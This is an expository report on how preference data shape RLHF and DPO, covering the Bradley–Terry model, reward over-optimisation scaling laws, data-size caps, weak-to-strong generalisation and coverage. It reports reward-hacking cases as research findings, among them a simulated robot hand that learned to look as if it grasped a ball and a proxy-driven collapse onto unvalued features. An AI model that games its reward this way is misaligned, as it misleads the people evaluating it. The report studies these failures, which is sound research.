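# How preference-based alignment depends on its preference data

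## What a preference dataset is and how it steers a model

Preference-based alignment is a late stage in the training of a large language model. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, have a person or another model pick the better response in each pair, and train the model to produce more responses like those the labellers picked. This stage follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good example answers. After those two stages, a model can hold a conversation, but its answers may still be unhelpful, misleading or unsafe. Since OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, developers have usually added a preference stage to address these problems.

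*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives two reasons to collect comparisons rather than more example answers. Judging two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct answer for a model to copy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of what imitating human text gets wrong. If half of all people believe a misconception, a model should learn that the misconception is common, but it should not assert it in half of its answers. Comparisons pick out the wanted behaviour from everything the model could do, and the model can learn what people want only as far as the comparisons show it.

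### From a prompt to a label

A preference dataset is a collection of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a verdict on which response is better. Practitioners call the preferred response "chosen" and the other "rejected". The survey by Liu and colleagues gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answers that the president is Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and adds that this can change and the user should check a recent source. The labeller preferred GPT-4's answer.

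Building most datasets involves more steps than this. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at NVIDIA built an open dataset of 40,476 samples. The prompts came from two public collections of real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, two language models from a pool of 17 each wrote a response. Three to five people then independently compared the two responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They could also declare neither response valid, and the team discarded any sample that received even one such verdict.

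Next the team kept the three scores that agreed best, and discarded the sample if those three were more than two points apart. They averaged the three scores and rounded the result to a whole number to get the label. Suppose four annotators give 2, 2, 1 and −1. The team drops the −1, and the rest average 1.67, so the label is 2, which means the second response is better. The team published samples that averaged zero, which are ties, but did not train reward models on them.

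Many developers simplify further. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook with the same title as the survey, that they often collect graded scores but train only on which response won. "Much better" and "slightly better" then count the same.

### What the dataset fixes, and who made which part

*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) describes how a preference pair is made in three draws. A prompt is drawn from a distribution of prompts, two responses are drawn from a model's distribution of responses to that prompt, and a label is drawn from a distribution of preferences between the two responses. A dataset fixes four things: these three distributions and the number of pairs drawn from them.

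The prompts determine which situations the comparisons are about. HelpSteer3-Preference has 8,857 code samples, 38% of them in Python and 1.1% in Rust, so there are only about a hundred comparisons from which to learn what a good answer about Rust looks like. The responses determine which behaviours are compared with each other, which is known as coverage. The labels determine the direction of training, and the number of pairs limits how precisely anyone can estimate that direction. A developer can change any of the four without changing the others, for instance by having different people label the same responses, or by asking the same people the same question about new responses.

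The phrase "AI-generated preference data" can mean that a model wrote the responses or that a model chose between them. Together, *DCRM* (Wang et al., 2025), a paper on measuring the quality of response pairs, and *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) describe most of the combinations.

| Data | Who wrote the responses | Who picked the better one |
|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant (2023) | People | People |
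| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Language models | People |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | Language models | GPT-4 |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Language models | GPT-4o |
| Delta-learning pairs (2025) | A small model and an even smaller one | Nobody: the larger model's response always counts as better |

Every row but the first is AI-generated in the first sense. Only UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 have AI labels, meaning preference labels from a model. Reinforcement learning on a reward learned from human labels is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. With AI labels, it is called RLAIF. Model-written responses are normal in both, so their presence is weak evidence of whose judgement the data contain.

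### The Bradley–Terry model

A label is all or nothing, while quality comes in degrees. To get from one to the other, nearly all preference training relies on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

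$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, a gap of 2 about 0.88 and a gap of 3 about 0.95. The model therefore allows for some labels that favour the response with the lower reward, about 27 in every 100 at a gap of 1.

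Because only gaps enter the formula, only gaps can come out of the data. Add 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt and each predicted preference stays exactly as it was. A reward of 7 therefore means nothing by itself. Rafailov and colleagues make the point formally: two reward functions that differ only by some amount per prompt predict the same preferences, and they also lead to the same best policy under the training objective below. (The policy is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses.)

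### The reward-model route

The older way to use the pairs has two steps. First, developers train a reward model, which gives each response a score. They usually take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and put in its place a small component that outputs a single number. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss on a pair, the quantity that training pushes down, is

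$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 1.31 when it scores the chosen response 1 point lower. Training adjusts the scores to fit the labels as closely as possible.

In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response. Liu and colleagues show that fitting it then amounts to ordinary logistic regression on the *differences* in features between the two responses in each pair. So if both responses in every pair have the same tone, the data cannot determine the weight on tone, however many pairs there are.

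In the second step the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, traditionally Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective has a brake in it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference policy's, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it was trained on. A policy that moves too far from that text can get high scores for responses that no labeller judged. The penalty also keeps the policy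 from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If the reference policy produces two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. When β is small, a modest difference in reward therefore almost entirely determines which of the two the trained model produces, even if that difference comes from an error in the reward.

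### The direct route

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact form above and turned it round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term contains $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute in practice. But it is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards. In the subtraction it cancels. What remains goes into the reward-model loss in place of the reward:

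$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The policy now acts as its own reward model. Its implied reward for a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability at the start of training. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the policy's ranking of the pair disagrees with the label. This is sensible when the label is right, but if the label is wrong, a policy that ranks the pair correctly gets an especially large update in the wrong direction.

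DPO keeps the KL penalty, which is implicit in the ratios to the reference policy. It also keeps the assumption that a single reward explains everyone's choices.

### Where "better" comes from

In both losses, only the subscripts $w$ and $l$ distinguish a good response from a bad one. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, accordingly argues that optimisation algorithms do not by themselves determine the direction of alignment.

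An experiment by Geng and colleagues shows this clearly. They defined the better response as the one with more bold section headings, a criterion that a script can count but that has no other merit. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, initially produced 5.9 headings per answer. After DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two, it produced 81.1. With the same algorithm, it produced 1.1 when the labels were reversed and 6.1, almost no change, when both responses had three headings. The first result also shows how far a model can extrapolate beyond its data. No response in the data had more than three headings, yet the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading because nothing in the pairs indicated when to stop.

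*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general result for DPO that does not rely on the Bradley–Terry assumption. If chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the loss is the reference policy multiplied by $(\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$. A response gains probability to the extent that it appears more often among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, whatever the reason.

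The result also depends on the reference policy, which brings abilities and tendencies from pretraining and fine-tuning, and on β, which limits how far the model moves from that policy. It depends too on how the network generalises from the pairs to new prompts. The training signal about which response should win still comes from the labels.

### On-policy data

In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" strictly means that the data for each update come from the newest version of the policy. Lambert notes that people use the word more loosely with preference data, for responses from the current family of models. In this report, on-policy data means preference pairs whose responses came from the model being trained or a close predecessor, and all other pairs are off-policy.

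The term thus describes a relation between a dataset and a model. The pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference come from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, so they are off-policy for almost any model trained on them today. DPO can still use them because, as *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) observes, the method does not rely on how the responses were generated. The general recipe from Rafailov and colleagues starts on-policy, with both responses sampled from the reference policy and then labeled by people. They add that in practice people would rather reuse a public preference dataset than collect a new one. When the model behind such a dataset was not available, they first fine-tuned their own model on the chosen responses to bring the reference policy closer to the data.

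PPO generates fresh responses from the current policy throughout training, but no labeller looks at them. The reward model scores them, using what it learned from preference pairs that may be much older.

Lambert says on-policy pairs are particularly important for effective training, though he concedes that the need for them is not well documented. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* that on-policy pairs helped some models more than a fixed dataset did and helped others less.

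### What a label can and cannot mean

A label records which of two responses someone judged better, so the preferred response may still be incorrect or even bad. In the PRISM pair, the label favouring GPT-4's answer would be the same if both answers had named the wrong president and the labeller had merely liked the advice to check. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators could make only one absolute judgement, that neither response was valid, and it was used only to remove samples.

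A relative judgement can be useful even when both responses are poor. Geng and colleagues removed every response in UltraFeedback that came from a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, then trained the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. Training it to imitate the chosen responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, as one would expect from copying weaker models. DPO on the same pairs raised the average slightly, to 64.5. The results differ so much because DPO uses the difference between the responses in each pair instead of treating the chosen one as an answer to copy.

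All of this assumes that the labels are correct, but they can mislead in three ways. Label noise is random error, such as a lapse of attention or a misread instruction, and it averages out as independent labels accumulate. Label bias is systematic error, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not remove it. Disagreement is a real difference in what labellers want, so a single label per pair misrepresents some of them even if nobody made a mistake.

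*ABC-Align* (2026) models noise and bias in a simulation where the true reward is a weighted sum of features. Noise adds a new random number, with an average of zero, to each comparison, while bias shifts the weights by the same amount in every label.

Real labels do not come sorted in this way. For example, *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which examined pairs on which annotators split, notes that labels favour longer responses in aggregate, but also finds that individual annotators often disagree about how long a response should be. A single vote for the longer answer could reflect a shared bias, a personal taste or a careless click. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise a further possibility, that the labeller had no preference and chose one because the task required it.

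## How much improvement a given number of comparisons can support

The number of comparisons is the easiest part of a preference dataset to count. The claim that it limits what training can achieve rests on three premises:

- Optimising harder against a learned reward does not make up for what the reward model never learned.
- A fixed number of comparisons gives only limited information about which responses people would prefer.
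- The model in training has no other source of that information.

If all three premises hold, the number of comparisons limits how much the model can improve, and further training on the same data cannot raise that limit. The premise about optimisation has the oldest and strongest evidence. The premise that the model has no other source of information is false as stated, but it is hard to tell how much this matters.

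### Over-optimisation

If training pushes a policy hard enough towards high scores from a reward model, the policy starts producing responses that score well because of features people do not value. This is called reward over-optimisation, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true reward at many points during training, which would take an enormous number of human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a simulated labeller instead. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, called it the "gold" reward model, and defined its scores as the true reward. They used it to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on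 those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

Under both methods the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that two simple formulas fit the gold score:

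$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. For best-of-n, the score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell.

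Random error in the proxy explains only part of this. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects equally for quality and noise, so the gold score improves half as much as the proxy score. Noise of this simple kind slows the rise in the gold score but never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if the longer answer was better in every comparison, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, well past the length at which people stop liking them. The model that learned to put headings on nearly every word went wrong in much the same way.

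In these experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the run early. It did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, though the team warns that this result may depend on their settings. Doing without a separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments of the responses in place of the gold score.

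With the proxy fixed at 12 million parameters, more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula linking α and β to the number of comparisons. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

In a check reported in a footnote, training the proxy reward models on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. More training steps could not make up for the proxies' lack of information.

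### A cap that depends on the number of comparisons

Four years later, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposed a formula for the missing dependence, derived from a simplified model of alignment in which everything can be counted.

The model has a large set of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. A labeller compares $M$ pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the later prompt. The starting policy is "reward-blind", meaning that it picks a relevant response without any information about rewards, so its expected reward is μ. The trained policy uses the labels to pick a response, but its KL divergence from the starting policy may not exceed $K$. Its gain Δ is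 its expected reward minus μ.

The quantity $p$ stands in for how useful comparisons made for one prompt are for another. At $p = 1$, every response that anyone compared would be a candidate answer to any given prompt, while at $p = 0.001$ only one in a thousand would be.

Whatever algorithm produces the trained policy, its gain obeys

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where the logarithm is the natural one. The formula contains two caps, one from the KL budget and one from the data, and the lower one applies. The proof takes them one at a time.

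**The cap from the KL budget.** Under the reward-blind policy, the reward of the chosen response behaves like an ordinary draw from the normal distribution, so the average of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ is at most $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$ for any positive number $t$. A standard inequality from information theory limits how far the average of any quantity $f$ can rise when one distribution replaces another. The new average is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the old average of $e^f$. Setting $f = t(R-\mu)$ and dividing by $t$ gives

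$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This holds for every $t$, and the right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

**The cap from the data.** A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different responses. The labels carry no information about any of the others, so if the policy picks one of those, its expected reward is μ and it gains nothing. All of the gain must come from responses that are relevant to the prompt and also appear in some comparison, and on average there are at most $2pM$ of these. The policy can do no better than choose the best of them. Let $Z$ be the amount by which the best one exceeds μ, or zero if none does. Then $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over those responses, so its average satisfies

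$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{tZ} \le 1 + 2pM\exp(t^2\sigma^2/2) \le (1+2pM)\exp(t^2\sigma^2/2)$$

The average of $Z$, multiplied by $t$, is no larger than the logarithm of the left-hand side, which is a case of Jensen's inequality. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ therefore gives

$$\Delta \le \mathbb{E}\,Z \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This is the earlier expression with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, and the best choice of $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

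This second argument depends on which responses the labeller compared, and hardly at all on the labels themselves. It would be the same if the labeller had given each response an exact numerical score. The same cap therefore applies when labels are noisy, though noise makes it harder to approach. The cap rises slowly because very good responses are rare, so a labeller has to look at many times more responses to find one a little better than the best so far.

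With σ = 1 and $p$ = 0.001, the numbers come out as follows.

| Comparisons | Relevant responses that someone compared (average, at most) | Highest possible gain | KL budget at which the data become the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 3.9 | 7.6 |
| 100,000,000 | 200,000 | 4.9 | 12.2 |

Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the cap by about 58%, and the next hundredfold increase raises it by about 27%. The last column helps decide how hard to optimise. In best-of-n sampling the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so a budget of 3.0 corresponds to picking from about 56 responses and a budget of 7.6 to picking from about 5,400. Picking from 5,400 responses with a reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons goes far past the point where this theorem allows any further gain.

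These figures are upper bounds, and the first two rows may be well above what any real dataset could reach. Aouad and colleagues prove that a gain of the same general form is attainable by comparing every pair in a fixed set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which reveals the set's complete ranking. But the proof requires $p\sqrt{2M}$ to be at least 4, which at $p$ = 0.001 means at least 8 million comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons, the set would hold 141 responses, and for most prompts none of them would be relevant.

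In the theorem's model, a policy that uses its data as well as possible levels off at the cap and stays there, so the theorem does not account for the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. That decline comes from proxies that score unfamiliar responses inaccurately, which is a further problem on top of missing information.

### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues then ran a larger version of the 2022 experiment. Their gold reward model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and their proxies were Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, sampled 600 responses to each from a single model, and used the gold model to label 300 separate pairs per prompt, for a total of 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on datasets ranging from 600 comparisons to the full set, and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses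 each. For each dataset size, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached at any n.

For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for growth proportional to $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for growth proportional to $M$. The first curve also fit well for the larger proxies (98.9% and 97.2%). It still fit well when the team replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the sampled responses that imitates KL-penalised reinforcement learning.

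A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0% for the smallest proxy, and the difference was statistically significant only for the two larger ones. The fits are close because $\log M$ only goes from 6.4 to 12.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over that range its square root is nearly linear in $\log M$. The experiment gives strong evidence that returns diminish sharply, but much weaker evidence for the exact formula.

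The team also tried noisy labels, and drawing them at random from the Bradley–Terry model changed 33.6% of the 300,000 verdicts. The fit fell to about 95–96% for the two proxies they tested, and the plain logarithm fit slightly better for the smaller one. They suspect that with noisy labels the predicted curve is clear only in larger datasets.

The experiment also does not match the theorem. The dataset grew by adding prompts, and the test used new prompts with new responses, so the proxies were tested only on responses that had never appeared in a comparison. Taken literally, the theorem rules out any gain from such responses. The gains came from generalising from the text of some responses to the text of others, which the theorem represents only through the crude parameter $p$. The good fit therefore supports the shape of the curve but does not confirm the proof's explanation for it.

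A simulated labeller leaves other things untested. The gold model has a single, fixed set of preferences, and because its scores count as the truth, its labels cannot share a systematic error. Gao and colleagues point out that human labellers add a second source of over-optimisation, the gap between what they pick and what they want. They cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. More comparisons from the same labellers would have taught it to do this more convincingly. Reward models also tend to resemble one another, so a proxy may learn another model's preferences more easily than a person's. In the 2026 experiment, the team chose among responses that an existing model had already written, and left policy training and human preferences to later work.

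### What a pretrained model already knows

The proof describes real training least accurately where it assigns an expected reward of μ to every response outside the comparisons. This is correct for a reward-blind model, but pretraining exposes a language model to a vast amount of text in which people praise, correct, complain and explain, so the model can often distinguish a helpful answer from a useless one even if neither appeared in a comparison.

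Suppose pretraining had already narrowed down what people want to 1,000 candidate reward functions, one of them correct. Ten well-chosen, error-free comparisons, each ruling out half of the remaining candidates, would be enough to find it. The model could then score responses that no labeller had ever seen, and the cap of $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ would not apply. On this view, the model can already apply many standards, and the labels indicate which one to follow while teaching it very little about quality.

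The experiments with simulated labellers only weakly support this. All of their proxies started from pretrained language models, but Gao and colleagues' proxies stayed near chance until they had about 2,000 comparisons, and Aouad and colleagues' proxies still showed sharply diminishing returns up to 300,000. Prior knowledge may have improved the proxies at every dataset size, but they still needed more labels.

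### How far a model can exceed its labels

If labels mainly point to something that the model already knows, a model should be able to learn from bad labels and end up better than whoever supplied them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained a much larger pretrained model, the "student", on the small model's labels alone. For comparison they trained the same large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

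$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

The PGR is 0.5 if the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 70% and the ceiling is 80%. A student that copied all its teacher's answers, including the errors, would have a PGR of 0.

On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level teacher. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for confident answers, even when they contradict the teacher, raised this to nearly 80%. On these tasks, the quality of the labels did not cap the student's performance.

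When Burns and colleagues repeated the experiment with the comparison data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Training first on the text of the responses, without the labels, added about 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues list as an open question why students did worse on preferences than on the language tasks. They note that the pretraining text probably contained questions much like those in the language tasks, so GPT-4 may already have been trained on many of the answers. If so, the encouraging results on those tasks partly reflect human supervision contained in the pretraining text.

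The experiment also shows that collecting more labels from the same weak source helps only up to a point. With unlimited labels, a student trained to match them would reproduce its teacher perfectly, and the PGR would fall to zero. In practice, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on the true preferences often rose at first, then started to drop well before the end of its first pass through the dataset. It was still seeing new examples, but it was increasingly learning the teacher's mistakes.

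Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, ran the same kind of test on six public preference datasets, including HelpSteer3-Preference and UltraFeedback. A model with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters labelled the data for a student with 8 billion. With plain training, the student beat its teacher in 9 of 12 settings, by at most about 5 percentage points, and scored on average 1 point below a model trained on the original labels. The student came closer to that ceiling than in Burns and colleagues' test, but it had little room to improve, because even with the original labels the large model was never much more than 5 points better than the small one.

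When Le and colleagues tested the students on a different preference dataset of the same broad kind, such as another set of helpfulness judgements, the shortfall grew to 6.4 points. They attribute only about 1.2 of those points to the weak labels, since models trained on the original labels had most of the same drop. Changing the dataset thus reduced performance several times as much as replacing every label with one from a much smaller model. The datasets differ in prompts, writing style and labelling instructions, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered.

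Keeping the student's internal representations close to the pretrained model's reduced the shortfall to 5.5 points. This suggests that training on one set of labels can overwrite some of the general knowledge the objection relies on.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, compares human researchers with AI agents at training a strong model on a weaker model's labels, using a chat preference dataset. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four published methods, with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion, and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and found a method that reached 0.97. At that level, a student trained only on weak labels nearly matched one trained on the real ones.

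The agents, however, could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked, and the server returned the PGR, which it computed from the true labels. The final student never trained on a true label, but the search for its training method used true labels throughout. Other results in this line of work had similar help. Aouad and colleagues used the gold score to find each proxy's peak, and Burns and colleagues had to check against correct labels, which they call cheating, to show how much stopping early would help. A developer without such a reference would need some trusted comparisons to choose a method and decide when to stop, and those comparisons should be counted too.

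It is also uncertain how well the methods carry over to other problems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' leading ideas, using the strong model's own preferences to correct the weak labels, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's preference data and training systems. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise, because the model's preferences between the two responses were too faint to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that having the model choose A or B in a single token was too simple, and that letting it reason first might have drawn out more of what it knew.

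## Which responses the data contains

Labellers can judge only the responses they see, but a trained model can produce others. Coverage is how well the responses in a dataset include those the trained model might produce. Even perfect labels and an unlimited supply of comparisons do not make up for poor coverage.

### Two policies that DPO cannot tell apart

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy produces A 45% of the time, B 45% and C 10%. Labellers compare A with B thousands of times and pick A in two thirds of the comparisons. They never compare C with either. With β set to 1, the numbers are as follows.

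| | A | B | C | Average DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy P | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.637 | 0.05 |
| Policy Q | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.637 | 2.10 |

Suppose the preference data compare only responses A and B, and two policies, P and Q, both make A twice as likely as B. Q, however, gives a third response, C, almost every time. The DPO loss depends on a policy only through the ratio of A's probability to B's, so P and Q have the same loss. In this example it is the lowest possible loss, and more comparisons of A with B would not separate the two policies. Answering with C could make Q much better or much worse, depending on how good C is, and the data contain no evidence about that.

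Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the same thing happens whenever the data leave some responses out. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, it will still do so after the probabilities of all the compared responses are multiplied by one factor and the remaining probability is divided among the other responses in any way. Going from P to Q, the factor is 1/30.

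RLHF does distinguish P from Q, because its KL penalty is an average over the policy's own samples. Q keeps producing C, which is 9.7 times as likely under Q as under the reference policy, so Q's penalty is about 40 times P's. At β = 1, RLHF would favour Q only if the reward model scored C more than about 2.4 points above the average of its scores for A and B, weighted 2 to 1. DPO has a KL penalty too, but training evaluates it only on A and B, so it doesn't reflect how much more likely Q makes C.

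The penalty in RLHF adds no information about whether C is any good.

### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this difference into a theorem. They assume that the responses in the data come from the reference policy, and they measure coverage by how much more likely a response can become under another policy. Global coverage means that a single number $C_{\text{glo}}$ satisfies

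$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

for every prompt, every response and every possible policy π. Since a policy could put all its probability on one response, this requires the reference policy to produce every response with a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. Local coverage sets a limit of the same kind, $C_\varepsilon$, but only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most ε.

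DPO needs global coverage. If its implied reward has a mean squared error of $e$ on responses from the reference policy, global coverage guarantees that the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{e}$. Without global coverage, there is no guarantee. Song and colleagues construct a case with three responses, one of which the reference policy never produces. In this case, a policy can meet the same accuracy condition and still sometimes produce that response. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is then infinite, so it falls infinitely short of the best policy under the objective that DPO is meant to optimise.

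Online RLHF, such as training with PPO, can manage with local coverage. The extra condition is that the reward model's scores stay between some limits $-R$ and $R$, which developers can enforce by clipping them. The reference policy then gets an objective value of at least $-R$, with no penalty. The trained policy must do at least as well, and its value cannot exceed $R - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, so

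$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

The policy cannot leave this region, so the data does not need to cover responses outside it. DPO does not confine the policy this way, because its implied reward can be arbitrarily large on responses that never appear in the data.

Taken literally, neither condition guarantees a small constant. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and some of them must have a probability of $10^{-500}$ or less, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least $10^{500}$. The local condition has a milder form of the same problem. At β = 0.1 and R = 1 it allows a KL divergence of up to 20, which is large, and even a small average divergence allows a large change in a rare response. With a KL divergence of only 0.1, one in a hundred of a policy's responses can be some 22,000 times likelier than before.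 Song and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore have to assume that $C_\varepsilon$ is reasonably small.

In Song and colleagues' proof, the advantage of online methods comes from keeping the policy close to responses on which the reward model is accurate. The new responses these methods generate get no new human labels. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, misreads the result as a benefit of exploration, on the grounds that online methods generate their own data and so can find good responses that the dataset lacks.

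### What generalisation can and cannot repair

DPO works far better in practice than a constant of $10^{500}$ would suggest, because a neural network generalizes between related responses. Training it on a pair in which a clear answer is preferred to a muddled one also changes the probability of other clear answers.

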